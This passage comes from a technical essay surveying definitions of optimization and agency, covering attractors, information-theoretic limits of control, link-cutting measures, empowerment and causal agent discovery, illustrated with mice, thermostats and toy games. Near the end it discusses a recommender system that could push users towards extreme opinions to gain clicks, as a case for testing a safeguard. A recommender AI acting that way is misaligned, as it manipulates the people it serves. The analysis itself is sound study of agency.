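Three of the four mice form optimizing systems with different targets. Flint's definition therefore distinguishes the left-going mouse from the random one, which the outcome-based measures in the earlier table could not do. It also counts the contrary mouse as a successful optimizer of its distance from the cheese. If the cheese stays on the left, the ordinary and left-going mice both end up beside it, so the experimenter has to move the cheese to tell them apart.

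Without the limit of 30 moves, the random mouse would also converge on the cheese, because it is certain to find it eventually. From the middle, it needs 80 moves on average. Most physical systems have the opposite problem, because they leave their targets if we wait long enough. A house and its builders sealed in a chamber would eventually decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system tends towards its target up to some time T. *Defining optimization* likewise suggests treating optimization as a temporary property of a system's course. A time limit solves both problems, but someone has to choose the limit.

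### Every attractor counts

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system tends from a wide range of starting points. Flint acknowledges that his definition is very close to this. A later review published with *The ground of optimization* argues that the condition about disturbances adds nothing, because a disturbed system is just in a new state, and will still converge if that state is in the basin. This is correct as long as the disturbance changes only the state and not the laws that govern the system. The condition is still a useful reminder to check how wide the basin is, and in which directions.

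Attractors are very common. A galaxy with a large black hole may tend towards having a larger one, and Flint accepts that such a galaxy would count as an optimizing system. A bottle cap also counts if the target is its own shape, because it springs back after a slight bend. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization" and accepts them as optimization, because it considers agents the more interesting class. The draft of an alternative approach, *Robust Constraint*, rejects any notion of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless someone can show that the notion is useful.

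The review proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. A ball gets to the bottom of one valley, whereas an agent can steer towards its goal in many worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Under this definition, the ball and the black hole would be optimizing systems but not agents. This seems better, since "optimization" and "agency" can then describe different things, and a theory of agents can build on optimization, the simpler concept.

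### The size of the target

The target set has to be much smaller than the basin, but their relative sizes depend on how we measure sets of states. For example, a metal bar that is hot at one end cools to an even temperature. The even pattern is a tiny target if we count possible temperature patterns. But if we count arrangements of the atoms with the same total energy, nearly all of them have an almost even temperature, so the target is most of the basin. Flint counts arrangements of matter when he considers the whole universe, and concludes that its drift towards disorder is at most extremely weak optimization.

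We can also inflate the basin by adding irrelevant variables. Suppose we attach a thousand switches to a system, and each resets to "off" after every step. The basin now includes every setting of the switches, while the target includes only the setting where all of them are off. This makes the system look like a far more powerful optimizer, although it does nothing more of interest.

Probability is a natural measure of a target's size, and researchers have used it to try to connect Flint's definition with expected utility. They hope to show that an expected utility maximizer with more actions to choose from makes the surrounding system more robust. This measure is puzzling, though, because anyone who knows that a good optimizer is present expects it to hit its target, so for them the target is probable and therefore large. We could use the target's probability without the optimizer, but then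 we need Yudkowsky's baseline again.

One solution is to measure the target's size by how likely the system is to start in it. If the experimenter puts the mouse down at a random position, it starts at the cheese 1 time in 11, but after 30 moves it is there in more than 97% of runs. Someone still has to decide how to choose the starting states, but that is easier than deciding what the world would be like without the mouse.

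A target set also requires a sharp boundary between target states and other states, which some goals may not have. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible isn't aiming for a particular speed, and Flint concedes that the person earning money has no upper limit to reach. Some commenters therefore suggested replacing the target with a utility function that tends to rise despite disturbances. Flint worried that every system would then count as an optimizing system under some ordering of states, but he came to think that the idea could work with a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains the system. This measure would have to be zero for an ordering that ranks all states equally.

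### Trying the definition in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a simple artificial world in which researchers can state Flint's definition exactly. It is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules don't separate any object from its surroundings, so Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), make the separation themselves. They place a pattern p in a context c, which is the rest of the board. For a set of contexts C and a set of target states P, they define robustness as follows:

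p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the board that starts with p placed in c eventually reaches a state in P.

The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. Different contexts take the place of outside disturbances. For example, a context can contain something that will hit the pattern ten steps later.

In Conway's Game of Life, the counterpart to the ball in a valley is the "eater", a pattern that can destroy a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) and then regain its own shape. If the board contains only an eater and gliders heading for it in the right way, the eater ends up alone. A glider is more like the satellite, since it doesn't return to its old path after something deflects it.

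Krakovna and Kumar compare the capped bottle to a block, a square of four live cells that never changes by itself. The comparison is inexact because if one cell dies, the other three restore it at the next step. But a live cell placed beside the block can destroy it, so the block has a small basin. Whether it qualifies as an optimizing system depends on how broad a basin has to be.

They first counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because one or two stray live cells soon die and leave it empty again. They withdrew the example when they realized that every finite pattern can survive stray cells in the empty parts of the board and would therefore count. The definition needs a way to ignore disturbances that never reach the pattern.

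*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* illustrates retargetability with a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. Another example is a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer, whose target changes with its input. But if a small change to the input gives the computer a new target, anything on the board that changes the input will also make it miss the old one. The paper leaves open how far robustness and retargetability conflict in general. It also leaves open how to measure the size of C and P, so the exact definition still doesn't settle what "small" means.

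### Finding the optimizer

Flint would judge whole systems and be cautious about asking which part is the optimizer. Dovetail's wiki page *Optimizer* suggests a way to look for that part. If two states of a system differ in only one region, and the system optimizes from one state but not the other, that is good evidence that we can credit the optimization to that region. In the corridor, the system no longer reliably reaches the cheese when the random mouse replaces the ordinary one, so we can credit the optimization to the ordinary mouse.

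According to the page, the test can fail when parts work in combination. Suppose a heating system works only when exactly one of its two switches is up. If both are down, flipping either one makes the room settle at 20 degrees, but flipping both does not. The test counts each switch as an optimizer, although neither is. Backups cause the opposite failure. If a room has two complete heating systems and either is enough, removing one makes no difference, so the test counts neither as an optimizer.

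The liver is a problem for this test too. Removing a person's liver stops them from earning money, so the liver passes, as would any other part the person cannot do without. *Optimizer* partly addresses this by considering how much a region's surroundings can change before it stops producing optimization. A mouse can find cheese in many corridors, while a liver contributes to earning money only inside a body that does nearly everything else.

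Retargetability, meaning whether a small change can give a system a new target, is a sharper test. A small change to the robot's memory sends the ball to a new place, and Flint suggests that such changes may point towards something like an agent. Damage to a person's liver stops them from earning money but doesn't redirect their efforts towards another goal. This test has a limit too. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the target temperature, but the dial can't heat a room by itself, so the test finds where a system stores its target, which may be only a small part of the mechanism that reaches it.

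## Optimization as information about the world carried into action

Thick insulation and a thermostat can both keep a room's temperature steady. The insulation works the same way whatever the temperature is, while the thermostat turns the heating on or off depending on what it measures. Some researchers use this difference to define optimization as information about the world that reaches a system's actions and makes the outcome more predictable. Of all the proposals, this one relies most directly on a correlation between the state of the world and the action.

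### A limit on what blind policies can do

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what a system can achieve without information about the world. In their setup, X is the state of the world at the start, A is the action and Y is the state afterwards. A fixed rule, which may involve chance, determines Y from X and A, and only the policy can vary. Under a blind policy, which control engineers call open-loop control, A is independent of X, so the mutual information I(X;A) is zero. Under a sighted policy, which they call closed-loop or feedback control, A depends on X.

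Touchette and Lloyd measure success by the entropy that the policy removes, H(X) − H(Y). A controller that steers a system from many possible states into a few makes its state easier to predict, so the entropy falls. Their theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the most entropy that a blind policy could remove. If a policy removes more than B, its actions must therefore depend on the state of the world, and the excess is the least number of bits that they can carry about it.

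The 2000 paper describes B only as the maximum for open-loop control. In a longer treatment, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), define it exactly:

B = max [H(X) − H(Y)], over all starting distributions of X and all fixed actions

So B depends on the rule that connects X, A and Y, not on the actual distribution of X. It is enough to consider fixed actions, because a blind policy that acts at random only mixes their outcome distributions, and a mixture never has less entropy than its lowest-entropy component.

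The proof in the longer paper has four steps.

1. Take all the runs in which the policy chose a particular action a. In these runs the starting state has the distribution p(x|a), and the action never varies. The outcomes are the same as if a blind policy that always does a had started from p(x|a). Hence H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is on average at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). It follows that H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
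4. Therefore H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A).

The original proof used physics instead. It treated the system, the controller and their surroundings together as a closed system with constant total entropy. Touchette and Lloyd compare a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by observing its molecules and acting on what it sees.

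The theorem is about a single action. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider that too simple, and in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* they prove a related result for rewards collected over many steps. Whether either kind of information amounts to a model of the world is a separate question.

### Two games with strings

Suppose a computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely, so that H(X) is 5 bits. A player enters a string of their own, and the computer combines the two into an output. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

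In one version of the game, the output is the bitwise exclusive-or of the two strings, with a 0 wherever they agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Any fixed entry reshuffles the 32 possible strings, so it removes no entropy from any starting distribution, and B is zero. A player who sees the first two digits can copy them into the entry and put zeros in the other places. The output then starts with two zeros, followed by three unpredictable digits, and its entropy is 3 bits. Each digit the player sees removes exactly one bit. Touchette and Lloyd use the one-digit case of this game to show that their bound is tight, meaning that a policy can reach it.

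In the other version, the player has to guess the secret string. If the guess is right, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the secret string. A player who sees nothing does best by guessing any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, and its entropy is 4.94 bits. A player who sees some digits can copy them and fill the remaining places with ones.

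| Digits seen | Entropy left in the exclusive-or game (bits) | Entropy left in the guessing game (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the guessing game, seeing the early digits removes very little entropy, because the guess is still probably wrong. Seeing the fifth digit removes another 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total reduction. The common summary, that one bit of information gives at most one bit of entropy reduction, can wrongly suggest that the theorem also limits the gain from each additional bit. In this game B is 1 bit, which a blind player reaches when the secret string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, since guessing 11111 then always produces 00000. The theorem therefore allows a player who sees all five digits to remove up to 6 bits, and the player removes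 5.

Suppose an observer knows the rules and the outputs but not what the player saw. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, works through the case of four digits. The entropy falls by 2.17 bits, and after subtracting B the observer can infer that the player's entries carry at least 1.17 bits about the secret string, though they actually carry 4. The observer can raise this lower bound by changing the starting distribution. If the computer uses only strings that end in 1, the player always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits, so the entries must carry at least 3 bits.

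Another remedy is to replace H(Y) with H(Y|A), which skips the third step of the proof. In the four-digit case, this also raises the minimum to 3 bits. But the observer must then know the player's actions, and an observer who knows those can usually calculate the mutual information directly.

### Why the blind term covers every starting distribution

The theorem would be false if it compared a sighted policy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution, though that comparison would seem more natural. A harsher guessing game shows why. As before, a correct guess produces 00000, but a wrong guess now produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose everyone knows that the secret string is either 00001 or 11111, with equal chance. A player who can tell which one it is needs only 1 bit of information to always get 00000, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero. A blind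 player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy to 3.48 bits, so 1 bit of information makes a difference of 3.48 bits.

From this start, one bit of information makes a difference of 3.48 bits. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because B is zero in this game. A blind player who starts with a string that is already certain can guess it and lose nothing. The sighted player removes one bit, the most that one bit of information allows.

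B can also be negative, if every available action makes the world less predictable. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of the logistic map, a standard model of chaos in which each value x is followed by rx(1 − x). For suitable values of r, small differences in x grow by a constant factor per step on average. If uncertainty about x doubles at each step, a controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. In their simulation, a feedback controller held x near 0.74 from step 50 to step 150 by making small changes to r, and x became erratic again as soon as they switched the controller off.

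### Information that goes to waste

A policy needs information to remove more than B, but information doesn't guarantee that it will. In the original guessing game, a player might see all five digits and enter the opposite of each one. The entries carry the full 5 bits about the secret string, but the guess is never right, so the output is always the secret string and the entropy stays at 5 bits. Guessing 11111 blindly would have lowered it. In the exclusive-or game, the same policy removes all the entropy, because the output is always 11111. The player has equally good information in both games, but the policy suits only the second game's rules. *Proof Explained* lists as an open problem whether a similar theorem could detect that a policy fits both the state and the rules of its world.

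The mouse from the earlier examples plays a one-digit exclusive-or game. Let X be the side the cheese is on, A the side the mouse moves to, and Y whether the mouse eats. X and Y have different possible values, which the proof allows. B is zero. The ordinary mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the uncertainty falls from 1 bit in X to 0.72 bits in Y. The reduction of 0.28 bits equals the mutual information between X and A.

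Now suppose the cheese is on the left 80% of the time, and the ordinary mouse still goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its movements carry 0.18 bits of information about the cheese, while those of the mouse that always goes left carry none. Yet both mice eat 80% of the time, and neither removes any entropy. The ordinary mouse's eyesight leads it to the cheese no more often than always guessing the more common side would.

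The same information can remove more or less uncertainty depending on how strongly a controller responds to it. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures how far an object is from a target and moves it back by that distance. Suppose the measurement error varies as much as the object's position, and both are normally distributed. The reading then carries 0.5 bits about the position. If the controller moves the object by the full reading, it removes no uncertainty, because it replaces the original uncertainty with an equally large measurement error. If it moves the object by half the reading, it removes the full 0.5 bits.

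### Low entropy is not the same as a good outcome

The contrary mouse, which always moves away from the cheese, removes 1 bit, the most any mouse can remove in this game and as much as the mouse that never misses. We can predict its outcome perfectly, since it never eats. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a mouse that always gets the cheese from one that never does, and neither do the mutual information scores for these mice. In their 2000 paper, Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control, but note that control requires more than that.

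Even the claim about a prerequisite depends on the goal. A dealer shuffling a new deck wants the card order to be as unpredictable as possible, and a poker player who bluffs at random wants to be unpredictable to opponents. Wentworth splits expected utility into an entropy term and a term for how closely the world resembles a target, and the theorem covers only the entropy term.

Ignoring the goal also limits what an observer can infer. Suppose the mouse has a third option, to sit still and go hungry. A blind mouse that always sits still makes the outcome certain, so B rises from zero to 1 bit. The mouse that never misses also removes 1 bit of uncertainty, which no longer exceeds B, so the theorem can't show that this mouse has any information about the cheese, even though no mouse could eat every time without that information.

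*Proof Explained* asks whether expected utility could replace entropy. The most direct substitution gives a trivial result. A policy's average gain in utility is a weighted average of its gains over all pairs of a starting state and an action. A blind policy can match the largest of these gains if it starts in that pair's state and always takes that pair's action. So if B still covers every starting distribution, no sighted policy can exceed B. For example, if the cheese is certain to be on the left, a mouse that always goes left always eats, and sight can't improve its result. This doesn't happen with entropy, because a starting state that is certain has no entropy to remove.

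The way out is to keep the starting distribution fixed and ask how much information a given level of success requires. van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, call this the relevant information. It is the smallest mutual information between state and action among all the policies that reach a chosen expected utility:

relevant information = min I(X;A), over all policies that do well enough

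When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse can eat half the time without any information about where it is. Eating 60% of the time needs 0.03 bits, 80% needs 0.28, 90% needs 0.53, and eating every time needs 1 bit. Giving the mouse the option of sitting still doesn't change these numbers. The ordinary mouse uses no more information than its success requires. The contrary mouse uses 1 bit but eats less often than a mouse that uses no information.

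For van Dijk and Polani, the measure matters because gathering and processing information takes energy. An animal's sense organs and brain use a substantial part of its energy, so it may benefit from ignoring whatever doesn't affect its success, such as the colour of the trees it has to walk around. The original version of the measure considers each step separately, with a fixed distribution over the states the animal might be in. But an animal can choose a well-trodden path on which it has little to watch for, even if finding the path takes some attention. Their look-ahead version therefore adds up the information the animal will need over the rest of its journey. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, similarly weigh the reward an agent can expect against the information that it and its environment will have to process along the way.

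Unlike entropy, relevant information lets us rank policies by a goal, but an observer has to supply that goal. Relevant information is also a property of the task and its surroundings, not of any particular mouse. To judge one mouse, we have to compare the information it uses with the minimum that would have been enough.

### Cutting the link between two parts of the world

Touchette and Lloyd's baseline is the best possible blind policy. J. Bostock proposed a definition whose baseline comes from the system itself. He wanted to avoid asking what the world would be like if the optimizer did nothing or didn't exist, since the answer depends on what "nothing" means. He also wanted a single action to be able to count as optimization.

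To define optimization, we divide the world into two parts, such as a thermostat and a room, and assign probabilities to their joint states. We let the two parts affect each other for one step and calculate the entropy of the result. Then we repeat the calculation with the states of the two parts made independent, keeping each part's own distribution the same. The strength of the optimization is the second entropy minus the first.

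In Bostock's example, the room can be hot, warm or cold, and the thermostat can be on high, low or off. At each step, "high" makes the room one level warmer, "off" makes it one level colder, and "low" leaves it unchanged. A hot room can't get hotter, and a cold room can't get colder. A simple thermostat switches to "off" if the room is hot, "low" if it is warm and "high" if it is cold. Suppose the room and thermostat are equally likely to start as cold and high, warm and low, or hot and off.

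After one step, the room is warm in all three cases, and only the thermostat's setting is uncertain, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. If we cut the link, all nine combinations of temperature and setting are equally likely at the start, and the entropy after one step is 2.73 bits. The strength is therefore 1.14 bits.

A smarter thermostat anticipates the change. If the room is cold and the setting is "high", it switches to "low", because the room is about to be warm. All three cases then lead to a warm room and a low setting, so the entropy falls to zero. With the link cut, the entropy is 2.2 bits. The strength is therefore also 2.2 bits, about twice that of the simple thermostat.

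However, the smarter thermostat controls the room no better than the simple one during this step. If we count only the temperature, both score 1.58 bits. The smarter one scores higher overall because its own setting becomes more predictable. This matters a step later, because the simple thermostat may still be on "high" in a warm room, which makes the room hot. The simple thermostat then cycles through six states, alternately overheating the room and letting it get too cold. The higher score therefore reflects a real advantage, though it shows up in the temperature only after this step.

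The example also starts with the right correlation already in place, and the calculation doesn't require the thermostat to have measured the room. In general, an action can have mutual information with the world without the agent having measured anything. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which side to put the cheese on, then pushes a blindfolded mouse toward that side, the mouse's movement carries 1 bit of information about the cheese's location, although the mouse has detected nothing.

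Bostock's later version of the definition partly deals with this. It starts with the room and the thermostat independent and in completely random states, lets them interact for one step, and then compares what happens with the link intact and with it cut. Any correlation must therefore come from how the two affect each other. The simple thermostat scores zero, and the smarter one scores 1.1 bits.

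Part of any such score comes from the cutting itself, because making two correlated variables independent raises their joint entropy by their mutual information before anything has happened. For the smarter thermostat, this accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1 bits. Bostock subtracts it to get an adjusted score of 0.3 bits. With the same adjustment, the smarter thermostat in the original example scores 0.61 bits and the simple one −0.44. It isn't obvious which version is better. The adjusted score measures whether the advantage of being linked grows during the step, but a system that uses a correlation as fast as it gains it would score zero. Bostock also tried the idea on a thermostat with continuous temperatures, using variance in place of entropy, and the adjusted score was always zero.

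Cutting the link gives sensible answers for two of Filan's difficult cases. A cap that stays on its bottle is always in the same state, so it can't be correlated with the water. Cutting the link therefore changes nothing, and the cap scores zero. Cutting the liver's link to the blood would leave the body in a much less predictable state, while cutting its link to the owner's bank balance would make almost no difference. A cut, unlike removal, leaves the liver working and separates its activity from only one thing at a time.

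Cutting the link can also be useful without entropy. For each mouse, the table shows the unadjusted score, which counts only whether the mouse eats, and the chance of eating with the link intact and with it cut.

| Mouse | Bostock's score (bits) | Chance of eating, link intact | Chance of eating, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left-going | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
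| Contrary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never misses | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The contrary mouse and the one that never misses get the same score, but their chances of eating differ. Anyone who accepts the need for a utility function can therefore keep Bostock's baseline and measure the gain in expected utility instead of the fall in entropy. This baseline doesn't depend on what an observer considers normal behaviour. But a blind policy always scores zero, however well it works. If the cheese were always on the left, the left-going mouse would never go hungry and would still score zero. That seems right if optimization means responding to the world, but not if it means achieving good results by any route.

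Bostock has also measured optimization in small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, after training them with rewards. The amount of optimization mostly rose and fell with the reward a model received, which is encouraging because a measure of optimization should rise as a system gets better at its task. The models also typically had more impact on the world than they needed to get that reward. This is understandable, since a reward usually depends on only part of what happens, and a model can make the rest more predictable, or just different, without changing its reward. Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure removes this kind of excess, and Bostock's result suggests that the correction matters for trained systems as well as constructed examples.

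### What a system could do

Information about the cheese is useless to a mouse behind a pane of glass. The theorem handles this case correctly. If the mouse never eats the cheese no matter what it does, the outcome is already certain, so B is 1 bit and none of that certainty is attributed to the mouse. But we might also want to measure the link from action to outcome directly.

The mutual information between action and outcome is a poor measure of optimization because it is zero for a mouse that never misses, just as it would be behind glass. The mouse eats whether it went left or right, so we can't infer which way it moved from the fact that it ate. Good control generally has this effect. Touchette and Lloyd prove that if every action removes the same amount of entropy, a controller makes full use of its information only if the outcome ends up independent of the action. Similarly, a good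 thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees in all weather, so an observer with records of only the heating and the indoor temperature might conclude that the heating has no effect.

To find the link, we have to ask what would happen if the system acted differently. In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between what a sender transmits and what a receiver gets, over all the ways in which the sender could choose its signals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, apply this to the channel from a system's actions to its own later observations, and call the result empowerment:

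empowerment = max I(A;S), over all distributions of A

Here A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the system's sensor registers afterwards. The maximum assumes that the system can choose its actions freely, without regard to the state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues note that mutual information is symmetric and so has no causal direction, while capacity has one because the sender completely controls the signal. In effect, empowerment measures the results of interventions on the action.

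A system's empowerment is zero if it always observes the same result, however many actions it can take, and 1 bit if it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on an infinite grid can step in four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five.

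The effect of a box on the grid depends on whether the agent can push it and see it. If the box can't move, it blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits close to it. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where to leave the box. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box. Empowerment therefore measures only the influence an agent can observe, however much else the agent changes.

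Observation can also increase what a system can bring about, sometimes greatly. Wentworth asked how many extra bits of optimization a system can gain from observing one more bit, with optimization measured much like channel capacity. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows that there is no upper limit. For example, a machine might have a password of one binary digit and an output of 1,000. If the operator enters the right password, the machine prints whatever 1,000 digits the operator has typed, and otherwise it prints only zeros. An operator who has to guess the password succeeds half the time, so the capacity is about 500 bits. Seeing the password doubles it to 1,000. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows this because it limits how much uncertainty a system can remove from the world, not how many results it can choose between.

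Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a goal that any organism could pursue when it has nothing more specific to do. In board games such as Othello, players try to keep many moves available, and people seek money and status partly because these leave more options open. In a 10-by-10 maze, the cells with high ten-step empowerment were mostly those with a short average distance to all the others. If a predator eats the agent and its actions can no longer affect anything, its empowerment is zero, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive.

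We can't tell from a system's empowerment, though, what it is trying to do, or even whether it is trying to do anything. If each mouse can sense which side it ends up on, they all have an empowerment of 1 bit, including the random mouse and the left-going mouse, because they all have working legs and the same two places to go. If a mouse can sense only whether it has eaten, its empowerment depends on what we hold fixed. For a known position of the cheese, it is again 1 bit, because one movement leads to food and the other doesn't. If the cheese might be on either side and the mouse has to choose without looking, its empowerment is zero, because both movements lead to food half the time. If glass separates the mouse from the cheese, its empowerment is zero in both cases.

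## Agency as action that depends on its consequences

A system can have high empowerment, and its actions can carry a lot of information about the world, even if it would act the same way whatever effects its actions had. Some researchers therefore define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

### How the future can affect the past

Scott Garrabrant, who proposed the least-disturbance measure of optimization, writes in *Saving Time* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021) that "agency is time travel" because an agent is a mechanism through which the future can affect the past. Someone who carries an umbrella to stay dry acts because of something that hasn't happened yet.

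An agent's action depends on the consequences it expects, which may differ from the real ones. Someone who takes an umbrella to stay dry has still taken it even if it turns out to be torn and they get wet. Garrabrant uses the same distinction to explain how an action can seem to depend on consequences that it causes. The agent's abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the real consequences. He doesn't regard this as a finished theory, because standard causal diagrams handle such models badly. If one variable is a rough summary of another, the detailed variable determines the summary, so the arrow should run from the detail to the summary, but an agent's model comes before the detailed consequences it summarizes.

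An expectation could also match the real effects by luck. To rule this out, we can ask whether the expectation would change if the effects did. For example, if umbrellas stopped keeping people dry, most people would soon stop carrying them.

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint suggests that agents are devices whose behaviour depends on the consequences of their own behaviour. A car with every turn of its route programmed in can reach its destination only if nothing gets in its way. A car with sensors can move left whenever another vehicle comes too close on the right. A more sophisticated car simulates many plans for the next few seconds and follows the best one. Its search for a plan is a feedback loop inside a larger one, because the program keeps improving the plan while the car keeps correcting its course.

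Such a car usually works out where the other vehicles are before it decides what to do. It could search for explanations of its sensor data and plans of action together, but with a thousand of each, it would have a million combinations to consider. Flint regards beliefs as a by-product of separating perception from planning. A system can adapt without that separation. A tree, for example, grows less where something blocks the light, regrows lost limbs and adjusts its roots when its water source moves. As far as anyone knows, it does this without any internal search.

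Feedback alone doesn't show that a system acts because of its effects. A thermostat responds to a temperature that its heater helped to produce. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, because it responds to the temperature but not to changes in how the heater affects the temperature.

### Mechanism variables

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that charges the profit-maximizing price fits this definition if it would change that price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

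The definition uses structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For example, the room's temperature is an ordinary variable, and the rule that the heater warms the room is part of its mechanism. Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another.

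Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. The ordinary variables form a chain from the mouse's choice to its position to whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese's distribution q.

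Suppose an experimenter lowers p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Once the mouse knows this, it should choose left, which restores its chance of getting the cheese to 0.7. Lowering q to 0.1 instead also makes left the better choice. The graph therefore has arrows from both p and q to the decision rule. These arrows run opposite to the chain from choice to cheese, and Kenton and colleagues note that this matches Garrabrant's remark. The mouse can learn p and q from earlier trials, so the arrows don't require anything to travel back in time.

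This mouse doesn't see the cheese before it chooses, so its choice carries no information about where the cheese is in that trial. The information is in the decision rule it learns. If the experimenter tosses a coin to set p at 0.75 or 0.25, that rule carries 1 bit about the result of the toss, so an agent can have a blind policy.

### Finding decisions and goals by intervention

An arrow between two mechanisms doesn't prove that there is an agent, because one mechanism might change another for reasons unrelated to any goal. To show that D is a decision and U is a utility that it serves, an experimenter has to find that:

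- the mechanism of D still responds to the mechanism of U when U no longer affects anything else;
- the mechanism of D stops responding to the mechanism of U when D no longer affects anything.

In the ice example, getting the cheese counts as a utility. It has no further effects in the model, and if the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese usually was. The mouse's position is not a utility, because the mouse cares about it only as a means to the cheese. If its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice.

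To find the arrows, the experimenter takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. The experimenter then uses the test to identify decisions and utilities, and assigns linked ones to the same agent.

In *Discovering Agents*, a summary of the paper, its first author zac_kenton (2022) estimated that the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but for each pair the basic procedure may also have to try every setting of the other variables. With 20 two-valued variables, the other 18 have 262,144 settings. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the paper's main value is conceptual and that it hardly matters whether the algorithm is practical.

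Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each.
- After any change of mechanisms, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given what the other agents do.
- Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed way, so they never switch without a reason.
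- Only decisions have mechanisms that pass the test.
- The experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, in a way that the agents can learn about.

The procedure relies heavily on the fourth assumption, which rules out in advance anything that behaves like a decision but isn't one. The second assumption is too strict for most animals. For example, a mouse that sees the cheese but goes the wrong way a fifth of the time satisfies it only if the errors come from slipping rather than from its choice. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also report false ones.

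When a person and a robot share a goal, the first assumption fails and the procedure merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent that can reach its goal only by influencing another agent's policy.

Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a proposed safeguard for recommender systems, which might gain clicks by pushing people towards extreme and therefore more predictable opinions. The safeguard would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing them. But developers commonly fit such models to past clicks, which depend on how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks, and the system would learn a different policy. The graph therefore contains a path from people's reactions to the system's policy, so the system could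 be influencing opinions in pursuit of its goal and not just as a side effect.

### Swapping the passages

The same idea applies to two versions of the ordinary mouse, which sees the cheese and moves towards it with probability 0.8. One version can learn, and the other has a fixed reflex. The experimenter crosses the passages so that moving left leads to the right-hand side, and gives both mice many trials to discover this. The table also includes two versions of the contrary mouse, which always moves away from the cheese.

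| Mouse | Chance of eating before the swap | Just after the swap | After many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, can learn | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, fixed reflex | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contrary, can learn and avoids cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrary, fixed reflex | 0 | 1 | 1 |

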